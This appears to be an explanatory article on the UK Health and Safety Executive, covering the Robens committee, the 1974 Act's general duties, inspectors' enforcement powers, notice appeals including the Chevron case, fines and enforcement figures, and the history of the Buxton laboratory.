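# The UK Health and Safety Executive: inspectors, an in-house laboratory and the power to stop work

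## How HSE brought separate inspectorates and laboratories into one body

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the public body that regulates health and safety at work in Great Britain. Its staff draft safety regulations for ministers to lay before Parliament, publish guidance for employers, inspect workplaces, investigate deaths and injuries, and run a scientific laboratory at Buxton in Derbyshire. Its inspectors can order a firm to put right a breach of the law or to stop dangerous work. HSE opened in 1975 under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act). Until then, several ministries had divided this work, each with its own inspectors enforcing its own statutes.

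### Seven inspectorates and nine sets of statutes

British safety law grew piecemeal, often after a disaster. The government appointed the first four factory inspectors in 1833 to enforce an Act on child labour in the mills. Coal mines got inspectors in 1850 and chemical works in 1863, when the first alkali inspector began to police the gases the works gave off. A run of explosions led to the Explosives Act 1875 and an inspectorate to enforce it. Nuclear sites got an inspectorate after an Act of 1959.

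In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, asked Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead the first committee of inquiry into workplace health and safety as a whole. The committee reported in June 1972. It counted nine groups of statutes, nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations, five government departments and seven central inspectorates (full text in Payne, 2018, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*).

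| Inspectorate | Department | Main statutes | Inspectors in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Employment | Factories Act 1961; Offices, Shops and Railway Premises Act 1963 | over 700 |
| Mines and quarries | Trade and Industry | Mines and Quarries Act 1954 | 135 |
| Nuclear installations | Trade and Industry | Nuclear Installations Acts 1965 and 1969 | about 70 |
| Agriculture (England and Wales) | Agriculture | Acts of 1952 and 1956 | 44, plus some 420 part-time field officers |
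| Alkali and clean air | Environment | Alkali etc. Works Regulation Act 1906 | 36 |
| Explosives | Home Office | Explosives Acts 1875 and 1923; Petroleum (Consolidation) Act 1928 | 9 |
| Radiochemical | Environment | Radioactive Substances Act 1960 | 6 |

The laboratories were also separate. Mines inspectors relied on the Safety in Mines Research Establishment at Sheffield and Buxton, which had about 400 staff. Factory inspectors had an Industrial Hygiene Unit of just over 60 people, who ran more than 14,500 tests of toxic substances in 1971. Explosives inspectors used a military research establishment at Woolwich. Nuclear inspectors depended for reactor safety research on the Atomic Energy Authority and on the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran power stations that the inspectors licensed.

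A single chemical works could fall under four Acts and receive visits from several inspectorates, while about five million people worked in schools, hospitals, airports and other places that no safety statute covered. The Robens committee's most telling example was Dudgeons Wharf in London, where contractors were demolishing empty tanks that had held myrcene oil. Fire officers visited and concluded that the site was probably a matter for the Factory Inspectorate. The factory inspector could not tell whether the Factories Act or a set of construction regulations applied, and asked his superior. Two weeks later, before the question was settled, there was an explosion. The explosives inspectors had not been involved, because the petroleum law did not cover myrcene oil. The committee did not claim that the legal confusion caused the explosion, but it complained that officials had spent their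 time working out who was responsible for the site instead of who knew most about such tanks.

Policy-making was no faster. Officials from several departments had been studying controls on dangerous substances since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew, had reached no conclusion. New factory regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen.

### What the Robens committee proposed

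A merger would have cured the confusion over boundaries, but the committee also found fault with the law itself. It thought that there was too much law, that few managers could follow it, and that most of it dealt with physical things such as machine guards and lighting. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of any regulation. The inspectors judged that further regulations would not have prevented the rest, most of which came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error. The committee argued that having so many rules also did harm, because it led employers and workers to think of safety as the government's business. It saw "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies could achieve by regulation, and wanted those who create a risk to take charge of it.

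It therefore proposed a single Act that would begin with general duties, with far fewer regulations under it and more use of codes of practice. One national authority would run the system, managed by a board that included members from industry and the trade unions. The authority would take over the inspectorates, except for the six radiochemical inspectors, and would have a research division that could include the mines laboratory.

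Mining and farming interests objected that their hazards were unique and needed separate inspectors. The Robens committee answered that the Factories Act already covered chemicals, shipbuilding, docks and construction, with special rules for each. Dust, noise, electricity and explosive substances are found in mines, farms and factories alike, so it was wasteful for each inspectorate to recruit its own engineers for them. The committee also hoped that a larger service with better careers would attract specialists whom the small inspectorates had struggled to hire.

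Other witnesses wanted two bodies, one to advise firms and one to punish them. The committee called this neither desirable nor practicable. Inspectors had told it that persuasion usually achieved more than legal threats, but that having the threat in the background mattered. On that view, employers would take less notice of advisers who could not enforce the law, and inspectors who only enforced it would waste knowledge that could help firms. This evidence came largely from the inspectors themselves and so calls for some caution, though the committee also cited two independent field studies that dealt with how inspectors enforced the law in practice.

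### The commission and the executive

Maurice Macmillan, by then the employment secretary, presented the report to the Commons on 19 July 1972. He summarised its proposals as a single framework of legislation and a national authority to replace the separate administrative arrangements (Hansard, 1972). The 1974 Act kept most of this design.

Sections 2 to 7 set out the general duties. Employers must protect their employees and anyone else the work puts at risk, such as passers-by. People who control premises, people who make or supply equipment and substances, and employees themselves also have duties. Myers (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, describes these sections as translating into criminal law the duty of care that judges had developed in the common law. Myers is a former HSE official who writes with help from other former staff, so the book is an insider's history, but he goes through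 the committee's recommendations one by one and notes where Parliament departed from them.

Parliament's largest departure from Robens's proposals was to create two bodies instead of the single authority he had wanted. The Health and Safety Commission made policy and proposed regulations. Ministers had to consult employers' organisations about three of its seats and employees' organisations about another three, and its other members included a nominee of the local authorities. The Health and Safety Executive employed the inspectors and enforced the law. As Myers explains, the inspectorates needed independence from the interests on the commission, and the Act barred commissioners from any part in individual enforcement decisions. Because the staff were civil servants of a separate statutory body, Parliament could also give them wider discretion over their powers than it would have given people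 working for a board of outsiders. Inspectors in every industry now had the same powers to enter and examine premises, take samples and statements, and serve formal notices.

Ministers could give the commission directions, though Myers reports that none ever formally did. They had a softer means of influence in the budget.

The two bodies merged on 1 April 2008 under a legislative reform order. (Myers gives the year as 2009.) The commissioners became non-executive directors of a single HSE, an arrangement closer to the managing board that Robens had outlined. Their work shifted from making policy towards overseeing the organisation. The Act now forbids ministers to direct HSE on enforcing the law in a particular case.

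By then HSE had already begun to lose inspectorates. The Robens committee had hesitated to include the alkali inspectors, who were mainly concerned with the air outside the works, but did so because the same plant could poison both its workers and its neighbours, as a lead smelter at Avonmouth had recently shown. In 1987 the government moved the alkali inspectors into a new pollution inspectorate, making them the first to leave HSE.

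### Goals in place of methods

The general duties are an example of goal-setting law, which states the result that a dutyholder (the person or firm on whom the duty falls) must achieve and leaves the method open. The Asbestos Regulations 1969, which the committee held up as a model, required owners to ensure that workers did not breathe asbestos dust in quantities liable to endanger their health. The owner of a workshop that cut asbestos board might fit an extractor fan, wet the board, enclose the saw or stop using asbestos, whereas a prescriptive rule might order a fan of a stated size above every bench. After the regulations were made, the Factory Inspectorate published a technical note with the dust levels by which its inspectors would judge the result.

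The advantage is that the goal does not go out of date. In 1972 the law still included 1921 regulations for a lead-making process that manufacturers had abandoned, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, before the modern petrochemical industry. A technical note can change as soon as the science does. The disadvantage, as the committee admitted, is that an owner who has chosen his own method may not know whether he has obeyed the law, as he would if he had fitted a prescribed fan.

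### "Reasonably practicable"

Most of the general duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase predates the 1974 Act, and its usual meaning comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A miner named Edwards had died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and escapes liability only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not made this comparison for the roadway that collapsed, and it lost.

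An invented example shows what the word "gross" adds. Ten people work at a machine, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance every year of a fatal accident with it. The expected number of deaths is 0.0005 a year, or 0.01 over the machine's 20-year life. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, removing the risk is worth £20,000. A guard that removes it for £15,000 is plainly required. A £50,000 guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs two and a half times the gain, but the employer would struggle to argue that the disproportion was gross and should expect to have to buy it. Rebuilding the production line for £2 million would cost a hundred times the gain, and the employer would not have to do it.

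The Act does not set the multiple at which the disproportion becomes gross. Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the accused, so an employer who has not done the calculations starts at a disadvantage.

### Whom the open duties favour

The "reasonably practicable" standard favours employers who can argue their case. A large company has engineers to estimate the risk and lawyers to defend the estimate, and it can present what it already does as all that is reasonably practicable. A builder with four employees has neither, and would often rather be told what to buy. Witnesses to the Robens committee worried that general duties were too general to help in practice, and that using codes instead of regulations would weaken control. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* acknowledges that some critics still call the whole philosophy naïve and misconceived.

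The small firm's complaint had some basis in HSE's conduct. The Act obliges employers to write a safety policy, and businesses soon asked for a template. Myers recalls that the commission and HSE at first refused, because they thought the value lay in working the policy out and feared that firms would copy a form and file it. Their concern was reasonable, but the refusal was hardest on the firms with the least time to spare. Guidance for small and medium-sized businesses came later, after a government review of regulation.

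The main reply to the objection is that codes and guidance fill the gap. Section 16 allowed the commission, and now allows HSE, to approve a code of practice that describes one acceptable way to meet a duty. Ignoring the code is not in itself an offence, but if a firm is prosecuted, section 17 allows the court to treat the departure as proof of the breach unless the firm shows that it met the duty in some other way. A small builder can therefore rely on the code, while a large company can use a more sophisticated method if it can justify it. The old rules had also been difficult for small firms. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told the committee that many of the queries it received came from people who could not understand the wording of the statutes.

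That reply works where a good code exists and is up to date. Where the hazard is well known and the remedy is settled, a detailed rule may do better. Reported accidents at the machines covered by the Power Presses Regulations of 1965 fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The Robens committee thought this strong evidence for regulation in the right circumstances and kept a place for such rules, though it noted that the figures could not prove the regulations had caused the fall.

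The volume of law has also shrunk less than the Robens committee hoped. European directives, which tended to be more prescriptive, shaped much of the legislative programme from the mid-1980s. A government review in 1992–93 found wide support for the 1974 framework but judged the law beneath it "still too voluminous, complicated and fragmented", which is close to what Robens had written twenty years earlier.

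About 1,000 people a year died at work when the committee sat. HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) gives a figure of 138. It is hard to know how much of this fall is due to goal-setting, because the fatality rate in factories had already dropped under the old prescriptive statutes, from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, and far fewer people now work in heavy industry.

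### Inspection and permissioning

Most employers can start work without approval. Their legal duties apply from the start, but an inspector may never visit. In 1972 the Factory Inspectorate aimed to visit each workplace it covered once every four years. The Robens committee found these routine visits brief and superficial, and urged inspectors to focus on workplaces where evidence suggested problems.

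Under permissioning, an operator may not start or continue work until the regulator has granted a licence or accepted a written safety case for the site. Explosives factories, petrol stores and nuclear installations already worked under licences in 1972. Many witnesses wanted far more licensing, and some proposed a licence for every works manager. The committee refused, arguing that criteria broad enough to fit every workplace would mean little in any of them, that licensing takes up staff, and that operators might come to believe the licensing authority had taken over responsibility for the risk. It said licences should be kept for high hazards, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, and for activities such as demolition.

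That division has lasted. HSE oversees more than 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks that operate under accepted safety cases, and it licenses firms that remove asbestos. When a regulator has too few general inspectors, some breaches go unseen, but when a permissioning regime has too few specialists, lawful projects are delayed because nobody else can approve them. HSE completed 81% of its work on major hazard safety cases on time in 2024/25.

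### HSE's form today

One board now oversees policy, science and inspection. Gill Weeks, who came from industry to lead the UK government's *Public Bodies Review of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE)* (2023), found that the board had ten members, appointed by ministers, and was still tripartite, drawing on employers, unions and others. HSE is responsible for policy on safety at work, and its inspectors and the scientists at Buxton belong to the same organisation as the officials who write the rules. For some of its newer duties, HSE carries out policy made by another department. The environment department makes the policy on pesticides and some other chemicals, and the housing department had the same role on building safety. Weeks thought the competing demands on HSE were heavy, and recommended a senior forum where departments could settle priorities between them.

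HSE also shares enforcement with local authorities. Councils are the main enforcers in shops, offices, warehouses, hotels, restaurants and leisure businesses, while HSE covers most other workplaces, including factories, farms and building sites. Robens had complained that council inspection was uneven but advised keeping it. The statute on offices and shops alone covered more than 750,000 premises, too many for a central inspectorate to visit, and council officers already visited many of them about food hygiene or building rules.

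In the year to March 2025 HSE employed the equivalent of 2,986 full-time staff, spent £310 million and completed more than 13,200 inspections. It received £206 million from the government and £126 million in income and recovered costs. These totals include the Building Safety Regulator, which has since left HSE. The inspectorates that Robens proposed to merge had about 1,000 inspectors between them. HSE had just over 1,000 in 2021/22, though its remit was much wider.

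HSE is legally a Crown non-departmental public body, which means that it sits outside any ministry and its staff are civil servants. Its sponsor department, the Department for Work and Pensions, funds it and answers for it in Parliament. Government guidance allows a body to operate at arm's length from ministers if it performs a technical function that needs outside expertise, performs a function that needs political impartiality, or must establish facts independently of ministers. Weeks concluded that HSE meets all three tests.

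Weeks was less sure that HSE has the right kind of independence. A non-ministerial department, such as the Office of Rail and Road, has its own accounting officer and settles its budget directly with the Treasury, without a sponsor department. Weeks thought HSE would eventually benefit from that autonomy, given how many departments now make demands on it. She advised against the change in 2023, when HSE was still absorbing new duties and the government was in flux, and recommended that ministers decide by 2025. According to the accounts it laid before Parliament in November 2025, HSE was still a non-departmental public body under the Department for Work and Pensions.

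## What inspectors can order and how firms can challenge it

The 1974 Act gives its main enforcement powers to individual inspectors, whom HSE appoints in writing. A booklet that HSE issued in 2022 lists their standard powers, which range from investigating a workplace to prosecuting in court. An inspector can stop a production line on the spot without asking HSE's board, a minister or a judge, though the firm can challenge the order afterwards. Council inspectors have the same powers in the shops and offices they cover.

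### Entry, samples and compelled answers

Section 20 of the 1974 Act allows inspectors to enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think there may be danger. They must have reason to believe the visit is necessary to enforce safety law, but they do not need a warrant, an appointment or any suspicion of an offence. Inspectors can take photographs and measurements, sample materials and the air, copy documents, and order the firm to leave a machine or an area untouched until they have examined it. They can also take away an article that seems to have caused danger, or have it dismantled and tested.

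Inspectors can also require anyone they reasonably believe has relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The prosecution cannot later use those answers against the person who gave them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner, but it can use them against the employer. For example, if a fitter says under section 20 that he took off a machine guard on his manager's orders, the prosecution can use his answer against the company but not against him. A voluntary statement carries no such protection, so lawyers advise clients to find out which kind of statement the inspector wants (for example, Trethowans, *What powers do health and safety inspectors have?*, 2024).

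Ignoring a section 20 requirement is a crime, and so is intentionally obstructing an inspector. In February 2025 two inspectors in Staffordshire saw people climbing onto a cottage roof from the bucket of an excavator. The site manager said his name was James Bond, claimed that the men were unpaid friends and relatives, and threatened violence, and the inspectors withdrew. Section 20 allows inspectors to bring police when they expect serious obstruction. They returned with officers a week later, and he again told them to leave. According to HSE, magistrates convicted him in his absence in January 2026, fined him £3,000 and ordered him to pay £6,450 in costs. Inspectors have a wide right of entry in law, but in this case it depended on police support.

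### Two kinds of notice, and seizure

For a breach that can wait a few weeks, inspectors usually issue an improvement notice under section 21 of the 1974 Act. The inspector must believe that someone is breaking safety law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again. The notice must name the legal provision, give reasons and set a deadline no earlier than the end of the 21 days allowed for an appeal. Nobody needs to be in immediate danger, so a firm that has never assessed the risks of its solvents can receive a notice even if its workshop is well ventilated.

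Under section 22, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice if they believe an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The activity need not break any law or have started, so an inspector who sees a crane rigged for an unsafe lift can forbid the lift before it begins. The ban can take effect immediately and lasts until the firm has dealt with the matters listed in the notice.

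The Act counts disease as personal injury, so prohibition notices under section 22 can cover risks of illness as well as accidents. In July 2026 HSE for the first time served a prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, a firm that other employers hire to check their workers for early signs of illness. The provider had not created the wood dust or noise that those workers faced, but HSE found that untrained and unsupervised staff were doing the checks, so asthma, dermatitis and hearing loss could go unnoticed while the exposure continued. HSE then served an improvement notice because the provider had no competent clinical oversight and no procedure for acting on bad results.

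Disobeying either kind of notice is an offence under section 33, with a maximum penalty of an unlimited fine and, for an individual, two years in prison. The notice itself carries no fine, although HSE bills the firm by the hour for its work on a material breach.

Both notices rely on somebody obeying them, and section 25 covers cases where waiting for that would be too slow. If an inspector has reasonable cause to believe that an article or substance is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury, the inspector may seize it and make it harmless, if necessary by destroying it. An example would be a leaking gas cylinder in a workshop whose owner cannot be found. The test is stricter than for a prohibition notice because the danger must be imminent and the inspector needs reasonable cause, not only an opinion. The stricter test makes sense, since nobody can restore a destroyed article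 and the Act gives a right of appeal to a tribunal only against notices. Where practicable, the inspector must first take a sample and give part of it to a responsible person on the site. The inspector must afterwards write a signed report explaining what happened. Obstructing the seizure is an offence.

### Prosecuting firms and their directors

Section 33 makes a breach of the general duties a crime in itself, so a firm can face prosecution even if nobody was hurt and it never received a notice. In practice HSE, like other public prosecutors in England and Wales, considers whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

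Section 37 extends liability to the people who run a company. The prosecution must prove that the company committed an offence, and that it did so with the consent or connivance of a director, manager, company secretary or similar officer, or because of that person's neglect. A director who knew that machine guards were off consented if they agreed to it and connived if they ignored it. Neglect does not require knowledge, and can cover a director who should have checked but did not. A court can imprison a convicted director for up to two years and ban them from running companies for up to fifteen years.

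The section is easier to use against small firms than large ones. The owner of a five-person roofing company is often on site and gives the orders, so linking the owner to the breach takes little evidence. In a company with a dozen layers of management, the prosecution has to show that someone near the top knew of a fault in one depot or should have asked about it.

An authorised HSE inspector can personally prosecute a case in the magistrates' court in England and Wales, but HSE cannot prosecute in Scotland. *Enforcement in Great Britain* (HSE, 2016) explains that inspectors there report to the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, the national public prosecutor, which decides whether to go to court. HSE has recently moved some way towards the Scottish arrangement by setting up a Legal Services Division that separates prosecuting from investigating. The separation is useful because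 an inspector who has spent two years building a case is badly placed to judge whether to drop it. HSE's board minutes (2025) record that it asked the inspectorate of the Crown Prosecution Service to examine the new division that year.

### Why the burden of proof matters

Most of the general duties require only what is reasonably practicable. Section 40 requires an accused firm to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas in an ordinary criminal trial the prosecution would have to prove that it could have.

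Section 40 requires an employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more to protect its workers. If a worker loses a hand in an unguarded press and nobody ever worked out what a guard would cost, the missing calculation damages the firm's defence. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which concerned a driver who died under the load of his dumper truck, the House of Lords went further and held that the prosecution does not have to identify the precaution that the employer should have taken. The prosecution only has to prove that the employer failed to ensure the worker's safety against a real risk, and the employer then has to justify what it did.

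The rule is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, especially for a director who may go to prison, but the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2002 in *R v Davies*. The court reasoned partly that people who run a business choose to enter a regulated activity, and partly that they know far more than any outsider about their own plant and what it would cost to change it. The second reason is more convincing, because an inspector may see a site for only a day, and without section 40 a firm could improve its chances in court by not writing anything down.

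### Appealing against a notice

A firm has 21 days to appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal, which also hears claims of unfair dismissal. The tribunal can cancel the notice, confirm it or change its terms, and it can appoint expert assessors. It forms its own view of the facts, giving due weight to the inspector's expertise, rather than only considering whether the inspector behaved reasonably.

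An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the firm applies for a suspension and the tribunal grants one. The rules differ because mistakes have different consequences in each case. An inspector who serves an improvement notice with a deadline some weeks away has already accepted that the work can go on for a while, and a firm that had to comply while appealing might pay for alterations that the tribunal then found unnecessary. Suspending a prohibition notice by mistake could lead to someone's death, which is worse than the money a firm loses if the notice wrongly stays in force.

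Automatic suspension lets a firm delay compliance without showing that its appeal has any merit. Cambridgeshire County Council ran a guided busway on which three people died over ten years. Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions* reports that HSE criticised the council for appealing against enforcement action when it could have dealt with the risks, and that further deaths and serious injuries occurred in the meantime. The article does not specify which kind of notice was involved or whether the appeal suspended it, so the case may not be an example of this kind of delay. The council later pleaded guilty to two offences, and the court fined it £6 million.

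Firms also appeal to protect their reputation. HSE keeps a public register of notices, which customers may check before awarding a contract. It waits five weeks before publishing a notice, partly to allow for appeals, and a notice that a tribunal cancels never goes on the register.

### The corroded stairways in the Chevron case

For several years, English and Scottish courts disagreed over whether a tribunal could consider facts that nobody knew when the inspector served the notice. The UK Supreme Court settled the point in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018).

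In April 2013 an inspector and three specialist colleagues visited the Captain, a floating oil production vessel in the North Sea. The inspection was routine, according to Compass Chambers' *HM Inspector of Health & Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). Helicopters were the main way on and off the vessel, and the steel stairways and gratings leading to the helideck had corroded. One inspector struck a panel with a firefighting axe to see how far the corrosion had gone. The lead inspector concluded that people could fall through the metal and served a prohibition notice.

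Chevron appealed in May. In July it had the metalwork taken off the vessel for testing. The expert report, dated March 2014, found that every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel the inspector had hit with the axe. That panel might well have passed too, but the damage made it impossible to tell.

The employment tribunal would have kept the notice in a modified form on the facts that the inspector knew or ought to have known in April 2013. But when it took the test results into account, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice. HSE's inspector appealed and lost in Scotland's Inner House in 2016. The Court of Appeal in England had taken the opposite view in *Rotary Yorkshire* (2015). Lord Justice Laws reasoned that section 22 exists for possible emergencies, and that an inspector may be right to act on a danger that later turns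 out not to have existed. He thought that if tribunals could cancel such notices with hindsight, they would seem to condemn inspectors for doing their duty.

The five Supreme Court judges unanimously sided with Chevron. Lady Black's judgment separates two questions that Laws had treated as one. An inspector's honest opinion that there is a risk is enough to bring a notice into existence. On appeal, the tribunal decides whether the risk existed when the notice was served, and it can consider any evidence that helps to answer that, including evidence that came to light afterwards. A firm that repairs its stairs after the notice cannot use the repair to show that the stairs had been safe.

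Lady Black also gave the practical reason that an appeal is the only way to remove a notice that took effect immediately, because the Act allows an inspector to withdraw a notice only before it takes effect. Under HSE's argument, a firm that had proved its stairs sound would still have had a notice against its name, and might have had to carry out pointless repairs before using them again. HSE replied that its inspectors would not enforce such a notice, but the court was unwilling to leave a firm exposed to prosecution with only that assurance to protect it.

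HSE also feared that inspectors would hesitate to issue notices if a tribunal could cancel them a year later because of laboratory tests. Lady Black thought that inspectors might feel less inhibited, since a tribunal could correct a mistake. She added that cancellation is no criticism of the inspector, and that a notice binds until the tribunal cancels it. Ignoring a notice before then is a crime even if it later proves unnecessary.

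This division is sensible under uncertainty. The inspector can act early on incomplete evidence because better evidence can undo the order later. But the firm bears the cost of a mistaken order in the meantime, with no compensation under the Act, and better evidence is expensive. Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, wrote that notices had been hard to overturn before the ruling, even where a company could show that there had been no risk, and that the ruling had opened a way to do so. That route suits an oil company that can ship its staircase to a laboratory better than a small builder whose scaffold has already come down.

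### How inspectors choose between advice, a notice and prosecution

The Act sets out inspectors' powers but leaves inspectors to decide how to use them. To make those choices more consistent, HSE publishes the Enforcement Management Model, a set of questions and tables for inspectors and the managers who review their decisions.

The inspector first deals with any immediate danger of serious injury, by a prohibition notice or seizure. He or she then estimates the actual risk from the likelihood and possible severity of harm, and compares it with the benchmark, the risk that would remain if the firm complied with the law. Under the model, the inspector grades the difference, called the risk gap, as nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme. The inspector then considers the authority of the standard the firm has missed. One written into regulations or an approved code carries more weight than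 one the inspector has had to work out from first principles. The gap and the standard together give an initial expectation, which may be a verbal warning, a letter, an improvement notice or a prosecution. The inspector can then raise or lower this expectation based on the firm's record, the harm it caused and any money it saved by breaking the law, before a final check on the public interest.

A waste yard in south-east London illustrates the steps. In August 2022 inspectors found skips stacked three high, some bent out of shape, in an area where people regularly worked. HSE's *Fine for waste company that stockpiled skips and put workers at risk* does not give the inspectors' gradings, so the gradings below are only illustrative.

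- **Actual risk:** a falling skip could kill, and a collapse was possible.
- **Benchmark:** with sound skips in low stacks away from workers, the chance of a fatal collapse would be negligible.
- **Risk gap:** substantial.
- **Standard:** the need to stack heavy objects securely is well established.
- **Initial expectation:** an improvement notice.
- **The firm's record:** HSE had served prohibition notices on the same company in 2019 over stockpiling and the risk of collapse, which pushes the expectation up to prosecution.

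The company received several improvement notices that month, later pleaded guilty to two offences, and was fined £167,000 in May 2026. If its record had been clean, it might have faced no further action after restacking the skips.

The gradings still depend on judgement. An inspector who thought a collapse was probable would have found an extreme gap, and would have had good grounds for a prohibition notice straight away. The model adds a record of the reasoning, so that a manager can see where two inspectors differ.

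### Fines under the 2016 guideline

Since February 2016, judges in England and Wales have followed a Sentencing Council guideline, which does not bind Scottish courts. The judge first grades the firm's culpability from low to very high, then grades the harm by how serious an injury the breach risked and how likely that injury was. A firm can therefore receive a heavy fine even if no accident happened. The harm grade rises if people were injured or many were exposed to the risk.

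The starting point for the fine then depends on the firm's turnover. For high culpability and the worst category of harm, it is £160,000 for a business with a turnover of up to £2 million and £2.4 million for one with £50 million or more. Finally, the judge checks that the fine is large enough to make managers and shareholders see the need to comply with the law, and can reduce it if the defendant pleads guilty or if it would seriously damage a public body's services.

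This is why a few cases account for a large share of the total. In May 2025 British Airways was fined more than £3 million after two baggage handlers fell from height at Heathrow, and in July Tata Steel was fined £1.5 million after a contractor died at Port Talbot. Together with the Cambridgeshire fine that April, these make up roughly 30% of all the fines HSE reported for the year. Fines in the remaining prosecutions average about £90,000.

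### The latest counts

HSE presented its results for the year to March 2026 at its annual meeting in July and in a later annual report. The lawyer Kevin Bridges gives the main figures from the annual report in his November 2026 commentary, *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. The conviction rate comes from Gordons' report of the July meeting, *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

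| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | over 13,200 | 14,927 (provisional) |
| Improvement notices | about 3,200 | no separate figure |
| Prohibition notices | about 1,200 | no separate figure |
| All notices | about 4,400 | over 4,800 |
| Completed prosecutions | 246 | 265 |
| Conviction rate | 96% | 88% |
| Fines | over £33 million | over £34 million |

The figure given at the July meeting was 250 prosecutions, not 265, so the 88% success rate may not hold for the final total. If that rate is roughly right, HSE took more cases to court than the year before and won about the same number or slightly fewer. A lower rate is not necessarily bad news, because a prosecutor who wins 96% of cases may be preparing them well or may be avoiding the difficult ones.

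### Whether inspectors are too lenient

In *HSE is broke*, Rory O'Neill (2026), editor of *Hazards*, a magazine that campaigns on workers' safety, accuses HSE's leaders of "dramatically reducing enforcement" while a record 1.9 million people have work-related illnesses. Notices did fall, from about 7,000 to about 4,400 in 2024/25 (Rak and Desbordes, 2025, *HSE Annual Statistics and Report 2025*), and have since risen by only about 400. The link to illness is weaker, because about a million of the 1.9 million report stress, depression or anxiety, which a notice about a dusty workshop does not address.

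WorkSafe New Zealand made 12,880 workplace assessments in 2025/26 and issued 4,595 improvement notices and 1,081 prohibition notices, according to its *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026). That is about 44 notices for every 100 assessments, against about 32 for every 100 inspections by HSE. New Zealand also issued more notices in total, with less than a tenth of Great Britain's population. The comparison is rough, because HSE's notices also arise from accident investigations and British councils issue notices too. A high ratio may also mean that inspectors choose worse workplaces to visit. Even so, the gap suggests that a regulator working under similar law can use notices much more readily than HSE does.

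Prosecution is rarer still. HSE (2026) reports that about 5,500 investigations into deaths, injuries and other incidents were due for completion in 2025/26, or about twenty for every prosecution. Some firms are prosecuted only after milder measures have failed. Nofax Enterprises received nine notices, and HSE reported that the judge who sentenced it found the risks had continued over a long period despite repeated visits.

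The argument for this restraint is that most employers will fix a problem once someone explains it. An inspector in the Staffordshire case said that HSE takes enforcement action only "when the circumstances require it", and Rushmoor Borough Council's *Enforcing health and safety* likewise describes a policy of giving advice first and using the council's powers mainly against those who put others at risk. In the last quarter of 2025/26, 97% of the firms that answered HSE's survey said the inspector had given practical advice that would improve safety. In New Zealand, 95% of surveyed workplaces that had identified improvements after an assessment said they had made them or were making them. Both figures rely on what firms told their regulator, and neither survey included return visits to check.

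The time and staff required are a better argument for restraint in prosecuting. The skip company's case took almost four years from inspection to sentence, and such a case takes up lawyers' time and leaves inspectors less time to visit other yards. An improvement notice can get the same hazard fixed within weeks.

That argument justifies having few prosecutions, but not few notices. A notice costs little to serve and tells the firm what is wrong, much as advice does, but it also sets a deadline that the firm commits a crime by missing. Since *Chevron*, a firm with good evidence can also have a mistaken notice removed. The critics therefore have a stronger case about the number of notices than about the number of trials, except where a firm like Nofax has already received several notices and carried on as before.

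## The regulator's own laboratory at Buxton

In the Chevron case, an inspector tested a corroded walkway with an axe, and the company used laboratory results to overturn the notice. HSE has its own laboratory on a 550-acre site at Harpur Hill, outside Buxton. It is the main base of HSE's science division, which has 380 people, according to HSE's *About Us*. The division's staff work for the same organisation as the inspectors, whereas before 1975 some inspectorates had to rely on other organisations for scientific work.

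### From coal mines to every kind of workplace

The laboratory grew out of research on explosions in coal mines. In 1911 the Home Office set up an experimental station at Eskmeals in Cumberland. HSE's *Our History Timeline* describes this as the government's first direct involvement in mine safety research. The Safety in Mines Research Board later moved the work to Harpur Hill. Its station there dates from 1924, according to Buxton Civic Association's *Health & Safety Laboratory*, and opened officially in 1927. The site had to be far from any working pit, because people in a mining village might mistake the sound of a test for a disaster. Buxton's residents were used to explosions from the town's stone quarries.

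In 1947 the government merged the Buxton station with its Sheffield laboratories to form the Safety in Mines Research Establishment, under the Ministry of Fuel and Power. (The civic association gives the year as 1948.) The state took over the coal industry at about the same time, so the same ministry was responsible for coal supply and employed the scientists who studied coal's dangers. The scientists had little reason to study hazards outside mines, but some of their inventions proved useful elsewhere. In 1962 Alan Baker patented the pellistor, an electronic sensor for methane. Until then miners had detected methane by the colour and shape of a safety lamp's flame. The sensor led to portable detectors for other flammable gases. In 1964 the establishment finished a concrete test tunnel at Buxton, 1,200 feet long and seven feet high, on a bed of sand that let it shift when the gas inside exploded.

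HSE took over the establishment in 1975. This moved the scientists from the ministry responsible for coal to a body with duties in most industries, so their priorities widened. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people in 1974, had drawn public attention to hazards outside mining. The scientists were now closer to the inspectors, which made their work more useful for enforcement but also meant that HSE decided what they studied.

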